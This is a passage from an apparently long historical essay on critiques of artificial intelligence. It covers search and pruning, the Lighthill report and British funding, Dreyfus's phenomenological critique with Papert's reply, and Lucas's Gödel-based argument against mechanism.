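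Even when a game can't be simplified in this way, a program doesn't have to examine every line of play. Suppose a chess program finds that one move leads to an even position, then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a rook. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. This technique, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search. If the program considers the best moves first, it examines only about twice the square root of the number of final positions. Michie included alpha-beta pruning in his list of AI's achievements.

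A heuristic that discards unpromising moves saves even more, although it may discard the right one. The table shows how long a program would take if it examined a million final positions a second and had 10 choices at each step. In the last row, a heuristic leaves only two of the ten choices.

| Method | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Examine everything | 2.8 hours | 3.2 million years |
| Alpha-beta pruning, best moves first | 0.2 seconds | 5.6 hours |
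| Keep 2 of the 10 choices | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |

All three methods still take exponential time, so each would fail on large enough problems. But they can now handle much larger problems than before, large enough for many useful tasks. Programs that check the designs of computer chips routinely solve logical problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, where the number of possible combinations has tens of thousands of digits. They still cannot solve some contrived problems with only a few hundred variables.

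Lighthill's other objection, that the heuristics came from people, remained fair for a long time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second and judging them with an evaluation function that people had largely designed. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and random play. Its neural network estimated which moves were worth considering in each position and who was likely to win. The program used these estimates to guide its search, then trained the network to match the results of the search, so each improved the other. It beat the strongest conventional chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second.

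AlphaZero's training used thousands of specialized chips, so more computing power did help once programs could use it to improve their judgment instead of searching longer. Language models, which learn about almost every subject from text, escape the dilemma more completely. They are the kind of general, self-organizing system with a large store of knowledge that Lighthill argued the combinatorial explosion would prevent.

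Learning avoids the combinatorial explosion when a partly right answer is recognizably better than a wrong one, because the system can then improve step by step. Without that signal, as when a network has to find the ten bits that determine a hidden parity, ordinary training becomes close to blind search, and the explosion that Lighthill described returns.

Lighthill was no more cautious than the enthusiasts when he judged particular tasks rather than general-purpose machines, and several of these judgments failed quickly. He thought machine recognition of handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but a network could read handwritten zip codes by 1989. He also thought learning from many speakers would be feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Within four years of the report, HARPY was recognizing about 1,000 words, although from a limited number of speakers.

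### What happened to British AI

Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left the decisions to the SRC's committees, but his categories still split the field. Researchers in category A could apply for money as engineering or computing, and those in category C as psychology or biology, while those in basic AI had no obvious place to apply. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie called this a "shotgun divorce" between the engineering and psychological wings of the field.

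Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted for a decade. Neither gives the SRC's spending before and after 1973, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Some support clearly continued. In the 1970s David Warren at Edinburgh developed a widely used version of the programming language Prolog for a DEC System 10. Michie and Sutherland had both told the council that British researchers needed this American machine.

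In 1974, after an internal review, the University of Edinburgh replaced its quarreling departments with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and gave Michie a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. The report probably hastened his departure, since he had declined to defend his colleagues' work, but he and Michie had been on bad terms for years. The university would very likely have had to reorganize even without the report.

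The topics that the new department pursued are better evidence of the report's effect. Howe, who led it from 1977, says that automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation dominated its next ten years. Robotics, Edinburgh's best-known field and the one Lighthill had attacked most directly, is missing from that list and returned only with new money in the 1980s. Work on children's learning surprisingly survived, although Lighthill had called advanced teaching programs "singularly untimely and unpromising". Howe developed several for Scottish schools, and their usefulness may have mattered more to sponsors than Lighthill's opinion.

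Some researchers left Britain or stopped working on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who had been a doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh, had difficulty finding funding in Britain and moved to California, where he helped start the neural-network revival. The report may have contributed to that difficulty, but neural networks were also unpopular with most AI researchers at the time, including many whom Lighthill had criticized.

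### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Haigh's membership figures don't fit the much larger claim, made in popular histories, that Lighthill set off an international AI winter from about 1974 to 1980. The figures are for SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. According to his article in Communications of the ACM, the group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500, having grown by more than 20 percent a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

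Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. These figures are also hard to reconcile with a general collapse of confidence in AI.

The membership figures are a poor measure of funding, though. Joining an interest group cost far less than running a laboratory, and a student or a programmer in industry counted the same as the director of a large project. MIT or Stanford could have lost half its funding while membership tripled. Haigh accepts that any cuts by the US defense research agency would have fallen hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Their memories of a hard decade may be accurate but unrepresentative of the rest of the field. The figures also can't show what happened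 in Britain, because the ACM's members were mostly American.

There is little evidence that the Lighthill report caused whatever cuts American laboratories suffered. Congress had been pressing the Pentagon to justify its research since 1969, and defense funding for universities was already falling before anyone in Washington could have read the report. DARPA also kept funding its speech-understanding program for about three years after it appeared. American officials may have found the report useful in asking harder questions, and Howe believes it damaged confidence in the United States, though less than in Britain. But it would only have added to the arguments for what American officials were already doing. The evidence best supports a first AI winter that was British and mainly affected basic research.

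### Reassessment and the Alvey program

The SRC's successor, the Science and Engineering Research Council, reopened the question in September 1982 with a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the label "artificial intelligence". Since 1973, companies had begun to use expert systems in practice. These programs apply specialists' rules to problems such as diagnosing faults. Japan had also announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of intelligent computer, which alarmed governments in Europe and America. Howe says that Edinburgh's version of Prolog strongly influenced the Japanese project. If so, Edinburgh's work while funding was scarce helped to provoke the competition that ended the shortage.

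The government accepted the case and in 1983 launched the Alvey program, a five-year, £350 million effort to which industry contributed a large share. The program also covered software engineering, chip design and human-computer interaction, but AI was a small field, and even part of the money had a large effect. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15 and started a robotics group that worked on automated assembly and unmanned vehicles.

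Lighthill approved of the Alvey program, which paid companies and universities to work together on practical problems, as he had recommended ten years earlier. His approval would be hard to explain if his main objection to AI had been that the combinatorial explosion made intelligent programs impossible.

Lighthill's forecast for the 20th century was better than those of the enthusiasts he quoted, and his criticism of the symbolic programs of 1972 was largely fair. But he wrongly treated the failure of blind search and the narrowness of handwritten heuristics as evidence about all general-purpose programs. The report affected funding in Britain more clearly than the perceptron theorems did in the United States, because a funder had asked for it and was ready to act on it. But the council already had doubts about Edinburgh and about the cost of computers, and it would probably have refused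 Michie the expansion he wanted even without the report.

The Science Research Council might not have neglected basic research for so long if it had adopted the cheaper plan that Sutherland offered in 1972. He proposed sending promising students to the best American laboratories, buying one suitable computer, and supporting a few able people for five to seven years. People trained this way would have been experienced researchers by 1983, when funding returned and Edinburgh's department had four academic staff.

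## Dreyfus's phenomenological critique and its effects

Lighthill's main argument against general-purpose programs was that they would have too many possibilities to search. Eight years before his report, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had argued that skilled people mostly don't search at all. He thought they see what matters in a situation without working through rules, and that no programmed digital computer could do the same. His critique is called phenomenological because it argues from how people experience skilled activity. It made Dreyfus symbolic AI's best-known philosophical opponent and probably its most disliked. It also changed how a few researchers worked, but there seems to be no documented case of a laboratory losing a grant because of it.

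Phenomenology is a branch of philosophy that tries to describe experience as people live it, before they explain it with theories. Edmund Husserl founded it in Germany early in the 20th century. He thought the mind makes sense of an object through a kind of description, with strict rules about what to expect from the object. His younger colleague Martin Heidegger disagreed. He argued that someone using a hammer is normally exercising a skill, among other tools and for a purpose they may never put into words, rather than thinking about an object with a certain weight and shape. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty added that such skills depend on having a body. If Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty were right, a list of facts and rules leaves out most of what makes people competent.

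### What people do instead of searching

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed AI research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found early success on easy tasks, then unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. Researchers regarded the early successes as first steps. Dreyfus replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. His title compares AI researchers to alchemists, whose success in distilling mercury from what looked like dirt led them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

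Dreyfus traced the difficulties to three abilities that he thought digital computers lacked. One of these, fringe consciousness, is awareness of things one isn't attending to. In his main example, a chess player thinking aloud notices that a rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might win it. Chess programs also work through moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but he thought the player could not have found the rook that way. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, which leaves little room for checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus concluded that the rest of the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, had made the area around the rook look promising. He also asked why a player who could count out unconsciously would switch to doing it slowly and consciously after finding the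 rook.

Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what doesn't. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a planning program that solved logic puzzles using twelve rules for transforming formulas. They classed eight rules as essential, such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four as inessential, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program solved a simplified puzzle with the essential rules, then filled in the details. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the rules before the program ran, so they had done the step that required insight. Lighthill later made much the same complaint about heuristics.

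Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, and listeners understand it without an exact definition of "near". Dreyfus also used Bar-Hillel's example sentence, "The box was in the pen", to argue that understanding language takes more facts than any program could search.

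### Which activities a computer could manage

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Examples | His verdict on digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning nonsense syllables, looking up words in a dictionary | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, easy logic, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent |
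| Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | Not programmable |

Dreyfus expected significant progress on complex formal and non-formal activities only from "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype was the human brain. His in-principle critique therefore applied to one kind of machine. He never argued that all machines must be unintelligent, and he later accepted that an artificial agent with a body might be possible if its parts were sufficiently like a person's.

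Dreyfus also wrote that recent difficulties suggested digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. Even if such a limit exists, a few disappointing years are weak evidence of where it lies.

### Four assumptions behind the optimism

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why AI researchers had stayed so confident. He thought they relied on four assumptions.

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information with something like on/off switches. Nerve cells fire in all-or-nothing bursts, but Dreyfus cited evidence that the rate of firing carries information, and a rate can vary continuously. The psychological assumption is that the mind works like a program, applying formal rules to discrete pieces of information. Newell and Simon found that their programs took steps that people thinking aloud didn't report, and they supposed that people took those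 steps unconsciously. Dreyfus objected that this assumed the theory the comparison was supposed to test.

The epistemological assumption is that rules can describe all intelligent behavior, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it even if people don't follow them. One of Dreyfus's examples is a cyclist, who in effect stays upright by steering along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't calculate this, but Dreyfus accepted that such a formula can describe what they achieve. He denied that a similar description of a speaker's command of a language, for example, would let a machine speak appropriately from moment to moment.

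The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts independent of one another and of any situation, so a programmer could enter them into a computer one at a time. Heidegger's hammer is a counterexample because its place among nails, boards and carpenters' purposes makes it a hammer.

An engineer can do without the biological and psychological assumptions, since a machine doesn't have to work as people do. Dreyfus recognized this, and called the epistemological assumption weaker than the psychological one and therefore less vulnerable. His case against AI depends on the epistemological and ontological assumptions. Showing that both are unproven only removes a reason for optimism. To show that AI researchers must fail, he needed an argument that rules cannot capture relevance.

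Dreyfus also left a gap in his case. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but dismissed the idea on the practical grounds that nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He also accepted that one could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, but said that this would not be the kind of program Simon and Minsky had in mind.

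### Why rules about relevance need more rules

Dreyfus's clearest example of the difficulty is betting on horses. A program might do fairly well by considering each horse's age, jockey and past results. But sometimes another fact decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight between the jockey and the owner.

Suppose a programmer adds a rule that an allergic horse is less likely to win. The allergy matters only if goldenrod is flowering near the track, so the program needs a rule about when to check for flowers. The flowers hardly matter after heavy rain has cleared the pollen, so it also needs a rule about the weather. With thousands of such rules, the program needs a way to pick the few worth applying to today's race. If it uses another rule to pick them, it needs a way to decide whether that rule is worth applying too. If it tries every rule, it won't finish before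 the race ends. A short fixed list would avoid both problems, but the program would sometimes miss a fact that a sharp bettor would notice.

This objection is strong against any program that has to look up a written rule each time it judges what is relevant, but much weaker against digital computers in general. People also have to stop consulting rules at some point, and presumably they can because their brains respond to some cues and ignore others without using a rule. A computer can do this too, if it has learned weights that make it respond more strongly to some facts than to others.

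### Papert's reply

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also twice described how a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In 1967, two years before *Perceptrons* was published, Papert responded by arranging for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. The newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group, printed the game with Dreyfus's 1965 claim about amateur chess as the only comment.

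Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction. That is a fair defense of the sentence, but not of his claim that the boundary was near, since a much stronger program appeared within two years. The game is little evidence for or against his other claims, because Greenblatt's program could win without playing as people do.

Papert (1968) followed this up with a long and very hostile memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong", and accused him of treating difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported with particular programs as obstacles for all programs. His central charge was that Dreyfus mistook present failure for impossibility. Papert called this the "Unthinkable Fallacy", in which someone who can't think how to carry out a procedure concludes that nobody could.

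Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier. No finite machine could ever get past a Turing barrier. Theory barriers come from what researchers don't yet know, economic barriers from a lack of money or computer memory, and people barriers from a shortage of talented researchers. He thought Dreyfus kept mistaking the last three for Turing barriers. Dreyfus had remarked that the moon project was well under way while a machine that could read any printed page was still nowhere in sight. Papert answered that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget, and that several dozen kinds of print reader were already on sale.

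His best reply concerned context. Dreyfus had argued that each word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert pointed out that the same reasoning would make it impossible to solve

x + y = 101
x − y = 99,

since finding x seems to require y, and finding y seems to require x. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Values that depend on each other are no obstacle if a procedure can work them out together.

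Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had counted checkers as programmable partly because he thought a program could explore every possibility as many as 20 moves ahead. At Papert's figure of about seven legal moves a turn, there are roughly 80 quadrillion sequences of that length, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 2,500 years. Checkers was easier than chess, but Dreyfus had not shown that they differed in kind.

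Some of Dreyfus's examples weakened his argument. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the picture point by point would register the lines as equal. According to Papert, some existing programs already made the same mistake as people.

Papert replied to Dreyfus's horse-race example that people miss relevant facts too, and accused him of comparing real computers with a superhuman person who never overlooks anything. His reply removes the word "infinite" from Dreyfus's argument, but it doesn't explain how people so often notice the right fact. Papert had no worked-out explanation. He expected intelligence to come from a great deal of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, which would require a much larger system than anyone had built.

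He was right about the size. He described two kinds of extremists, the followers of Dreyfus and the romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organizing machines. He was wrong about the romantics, since today's most capable systems start with random weights and organize themselves through training.

### How the critique fared against written rules

Dreyfus's critique held up best against programs that depend on handwritten knowledge. In his 1972 book, he discusses Ross Quillian's program, which stored the meanings of only 50 or 60 words. Minsky estimated that great intelligence would take a million facts, and admitted that the programs of the time would "bog down inexorably" as their files grew.

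Minsky next proposed the frame, a data structure for a familiar situation such as a child's birthday party, with fixed features and slots that hold default assumptions until the program receives information that contradicts them. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of engineering, observed that frames closely resembled the mental descriptions Husserl had proposed. Husserl had spent 25 years trying to spell these out, but he kept having to add more everyday knowledge and eventually called the work an "infinite task".

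Symbolic AI also fell short of expectations. Minsky had predicted in the 1960s that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems in science. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. It accumulated many millions of facts and rules but did not produce a program with ordinary common sense.

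The critique held up less well on formal tasks. Dreyfus had written that there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not, although he conceded that this was only a practical limit. Deep Blue passed that limit in 1997, mainly by "counting out", or enumerating possible moves, on an enormous scale. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but a machine didn't need to play the same way to beat them.

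### Neural networks

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that neural networks might prove Heidegger right, because a network can learn to respond well without a theory of what it is responding to. They discussed a small network that Geoffrey Hinton had used to model family relationships. After training, a few of its units roughly matched features that people would use, such as a person's generation or nationality, but most matched nothing that anyone had a name for. Sharkey, a philosopher who shares many of Dreyfus's objections to early AI, complains that Dreyfus was too receptive to neural networks because of his own position.

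Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were not very optimistic about neural networks. They wrote that the networks might merely be getting "a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had. Their main worry was generalization. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps increase by two. People largely agree on which continuations are reasonable, but the examples alone don't determine this. A designer can restrict a network so that it generalizes sensibly on one task, but the brothers argued that the good sense then comes from the designer. A network that shared people's sense of what is appropriate might need the size and structure of a human brain, along with human needs, emotions and a similar body.

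AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, uses a network to pick out promising moves before its search works through them. Course slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, compare the network's learned patterns to fringe consciousness. The comparison is loose, since nobody has shown that AlphaZero is conscious of anything, but the division of labor is very close to the one Dreyfus saw in human players. AlphaZero also runs on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought unsuited to the work that comes before counting out, or searching through moves.

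### Language models

Current language models do many of the things Dreyfus listed as non-formal, including translating, solving riddles and understanding everyday conversation. They do this without handwritten rules of relevance or a human body.

A transformer first represents each word by a list of numbers that is the same wherever the word appears. Each layer then adjusts the list using the lists for other words in the passage, giving some words much more weight than others. After several layers, "pen" in a story about a toy box has a different list from "pen" in a sentence about signing a contract. The model can use a word to interpret others before that word's own meaning is settled, and the meaning can stay partly open as long as nothing depends on it. So the model has a working form of ambiguity tolerance, and it avoids Dreyfus's circle in roughly the way Papert said a program could.

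One can read this success as a refutation. Dreyfus said his target was the digital computer, and these systems are digital computers doing arithmetic on discrete symbols. They have no bodies, bodily needs or childhoods, yet they usually pick out what matters in a question. That contradicts the 1965 claim about non-formal activity. It also makes the brothers' suggestion about bodies and emotions look wrong, at least for work that people can do in writing.

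Dreyfus's defenders can read the same success as a vindication. Machines learned to handle everyday language only after researchers stopped trying to write down what everyone knows. The models acquired their skill from vast numbers of examples, and nobody can extract a tidy theory of the everyday world from their weights. The models have no bodies, but people with bodies wrote the text they learned from, and developers also train them on human judgments about which answers are appropriate. On this view, the models' sense of relevance still comes from human life.

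I think Dreyfus was right to doubt that programmers could write common sense down, but wrong that digital computers could not acquire it. Language models plausibly borrowed their common sense from people's writing. If a machine can get it that way, its lack of a body is no barrier to most office work, which is what a funder would most want to know.

The epistemological assumption has also proved more accurate than Dreyfus expected. A trained model is a formal procedure that reproduces much intelligent behavior, even though no person could have written it.

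### RAND and the reaction at MIT

Dreyfus's critique began as work for an organization that funded AI research. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked on computers there, to evaluate its AI research. Dreyfus gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, but the paper did not come out until December 1965. The online encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* attributes the delay to Paul Armer, a RAND computing manager who disliked the conclusion but decided that was no reason to suppress the paper. The paper sold very well.

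RAND's role gave the paper more publicity than authority. According to a notice on its first page, the views are the author's own and RAND reproduces such papers as a courtesy to its staff. ALPAC and Lighthill, by contrast, reported to agencies that were waiting to make a decision.

AI researchers reacted angrily. Newell and Simon criticized the paper vigorously, and Papert wrote in his memo that its charges against Simon were close to defamatory. According to a well-known story, researchers at MIT refused to eat lunch with Dreyfus. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA there, later said he had made a point of being seen eating with Dreyfus. Anthony Oettinger, who had served on ALPAC, wrote in his preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book that the targets of the earlier criticisms had "simply shouted loud" in response.

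The hostility didn't silence Dreyfus or end his career. He moved to Berkeley in 1968 and taught there for decades. In his 1972 book he thanked RAND and the National Science Foundation, which also funded computing research, for supporting his work. He even thanked Papert, among other readers who had slowed the writing but made the book harder to dismiss.

The field mostly ignored Dreyfus's main argument. In a history of AI that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, Newell wrote that the objection about context was "a nonissue as far as AI is concerned" and that the published replies had not engaged with it.

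### The researchers who changed direction

The best-documented convert is Terry Winograd, whose program for conversing about blocks had impressed even Lighthill. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that Winograd lost faith in AI after seeing how hard it was to extend such programs, and that he taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. They were not neutral, but Winograd's own publications support their account. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister with a doctorate from Berkeley, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. The book draws heavily on Heidegger and argues that designers should build computers to support people's work and conversations instead of trying to make computers understand language. Winograd later specialized in how people use computers.

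Dreyfus was clearly one cause of this change, but so were Flores and Winograd's own experience with the program. If Winograd had found its methods easy to extend, he would probably have had little interest in Heidegger.

Dreyfus's ideas also reached the MIT laboratory that had been hostile to him. In the 1980s two doctoral students there, Philip Agre and David Chapman, drew on Heidegger to rethink how a program should act. Most programs of the time kept a model of everything around them and worked out a plan before moving. Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi registered things by their role at that moment, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin, and responded to them directly, without keeping a full model of the board.

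Philip Agre and David Chapman argued against the standard kind of planning in AI. Their sources included Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger and sociological studies of everyday activity. They also had a mathematical reason, because Chapman had proved that this kind of planning could require an unlimited amount of computation. Agre later left AI research to study the social effects of computing.

The link to Rodney Brooks is more doubtful. Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that reacted to what they sensed instead of consulting a detailed internal map, on the principle that the world is its own best model. Dreyfus had quoted a very similar remark in 1972, and he gave a talk at the laboratory in 1986, around the time Brooks was publishing his first papers on the approach. But Brooks wrote in 1991 that although his work resembled research inspired by Heidegger, such as Agre and Chapman's, it was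 based on engineering considerations alone.

Brooks's denial is believable, because his own experience could easily have led him to the same idea. As a student at Stanford, he had worked with a robot cart that took about five hours to cross a room because it stopped every meter or so to update its map. The resemblance shows that Dreyfus had identified a real weakness in the robots of the time, but it is poor evidence that he influenced Brooks.

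### Why it moved so little money

Spending records give little sign that officials acted on Dreyfus's argument. In 1966, within months of his paper, ARPA-funded researchers at SRI were starting work on the robot Shakey. In 1971 the agency began a program on understanding speech, which Dreyfus had said digital computers could not do. Machine translation did lose its funding after 1966, but the doubts about translation probably influenced Dreyfus rather than the reverse, since his paper relied on doubts that Oettinger and Bar-Hillel had already published.

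Part of the explanation is that ARPA awarded money on the judgment of a few officials who trusted the laboratories. Those laboratories regarded Dreyfus as an ignorant outsider and could easily point to the chess game to say so. His argument was also hard to use in budget decisions. ALPAC could compare the prices of machine and human translation, but officials could not derive a figure to compare or a test to set from an argument about the background of human understanding.

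Following Dreyfus's practical advice would not have changed much either. He asked researchers to stop and think before investing more time and money, but he denied that the earlier spending had been wasted. For the short term, he recommended systems in which a person picks out what is important and a computer does the calculating. Licklider had argued for this kind of partnership in 1960, and as head of ARPA's computing office he was already funding it before Dreyfus spoke at RAND.

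### The revival

By 2026 Dreyfus's argument was popular again, mostly among people who had no connection to symbolic AI. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, describe it spreading through social media, faculty meetings and newsletters skeptical of educational technology. They think much of its appeal comes from the story of a lone professor who was shunned by experts and later proved right.

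Both writers admire Papert and repeat his complaint that people praise Dreyfus because they like his conclusions. They accept his point that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it, and they use it to ask what a student loses by letting AI write an essay. But they call it disingenuous to use his arguments to reject generative AI, because his target was the symbolic approach. That is only partly fair, since the Dreyfus brothers themselves extended the argument to neural networks in 1988, though this extension has held up less well than the original argument against symbolic AI.

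Stager and Martinez also say that Dreyfus's mistake encouraged people to stop working on problems that turned out to be solvable, but they name nobody who stopped. Winograd comes closest, though the methods he gave up did fail.

### The verdict

Dreyfus gave the best early account of why handwritten rules would not produce common sense. He was wrong to extend it to digital computers in general, and badly wrong about how close AI was to its limit. Symbolic AI would have run into the problem of common sense without him, at about the same time and probably at about the same cost. His clearest effect was on a handful of people who were disappointed by their own programs and found an explanation in his work. Of what they went on to do, Agre and Chapman's work is the hardest to imagine without him.

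A funder who took the paper seriously in 1965 could have usefully concluded that machines that learn from examples deserved more money. Dreyfus came close to recommending this when he called for basic research on machines capable of "global and indeterminate forms of information processing". But he offered no design for such a machine and did not discuss Rosenblatt's perceptrons, which were the closest thing to one and were already short of money.

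## The Gödelian arguments and why they moved little AI money

Dreyfus argued only against digital computers and accepted that some very different machine might succeed. John Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, argued more broadly that no machine that follows definite rules can do everything a mind can, whatever its design. In 1961 he published what he regarded as a disproof of mechanism, the view that the human mind is equivalent to some computer program. He based his argument on two theorems about the limits of proof that the logician Kurt Gödel had published in 1931.

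Gödel's theorems are correct, but most logicians think Lucas's conclusion doesn't follow from them. The argument also seems to have had almost no effect on AI budgets. Its clearest practical result was a theory of consciousness based on quantum physics.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, specified exactly enough that a program could check any derivation. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system is useless as a guide to what is true.

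Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers. His second states that no such system can prove its own consistency.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel needed statements about numbers that also describe proofs. He gave every symbol a number and combined these into one number for each formula. If the symbol 0 is numbered 1 and the symbol = is numbered 2, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. The system can then check by calculation whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another.

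Gödel also needed a sentence about itself. He used a formula with a gap for a number n, which means "Putting n into the gap of formula number n gives a sentence with no proof." This formula has its own number, say k. Putting k into its gap gives a sentence which means that the sentence made by putting k into the gap of formula number k has no proof. The sentence it describes is itself, because it was made in exactly that way. Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence, or G.

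If the system proved G, then a proof of G would exist. The system could check that proof by calculation, so it would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. A consistent system therefore never proves G. Since G is the statement that the system never proves G, G is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system, so the system can prove the conditional statement "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two to prove G, which is impossible. It therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem. Most of the dispute about minds and machines concerns the conditional statement.

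### From Turing to Lucas

The idea that Gödel's theorem separates people from machines is older than the field of AI. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) traces it to the logician Emil Post, who said he had thought of something similar in 1924. By 1941 Post had decided that the conclusion was invalid. He wrote that it followed only that people could not construct a machine able to do all the thinking they can.

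Alan Turing discussed the "mathematical objection" in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He accepted that every machine of the kind he was considering fails on some question. But he replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who shows one machine to be wrong has scored only a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought this missed the point. His argument has five steps:

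1. Any machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. A machine equivalent to a human mind would have to be consistent and able to do basic arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, such a machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person can see that this sentence is true.
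5. So the machine is not equivalent to the person's mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences forever would have a Gödel sentence that it never added. Lucas agreed with Turing that the question on which a machine fails is trivial, but he argued that a single trivial difference is enough to show that minds and machines are not the same.

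### The step that logicians reject

Most critics attack step 4. Someone who follows Gödel's proof learns that G is true if the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the system can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, the person must also know that the machine is consistent.

For a familiar system such as Peano arithmetic, that seems reasonable. But a system that matched everything a person can do in arithmetic might be as complicated as a brain, and looking at it from outside may not help. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a fairly simple version of set theory in 1937. For more than 80 years nobody knew whether it was consistent, so nobody could tell whether its Gödel sentence was true, although any logician could have written the sentence down. Randall Holmes eventually found a consistency proof, which Sky Wilshaw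 finished checking by computer in 2024.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the problem of consistency with Lucas before the paper came out. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas replied that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, while an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that people are hopelessly inconsistent, but it doesn't rule out a contradiction that nobody has found. The logician Gottlob Frege's proposed foundation for arithmetic seemed sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Krajewski compares such flaws to bugs in large programs that work well in ordinary use.

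The philosopher Paul Benacerraf offered another reply in 1967. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he argued that people might be machines too complicated for them ever to work out their own Gödel sentence. Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, answered that if he is a machine, it must in principle be possible to know which one, and that other mathematicians and even computers could help him decipher it. That might let him find the sentence, but it would not let him determine whether the sentence was true.

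Lucas's favorite defense was to present his argument as a game. The mechanist proposes a machine, and Lucas asks whether it can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent and not a model of a mind. An inconsistent machine could prove anything, so if the mechanist says no, the machine is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

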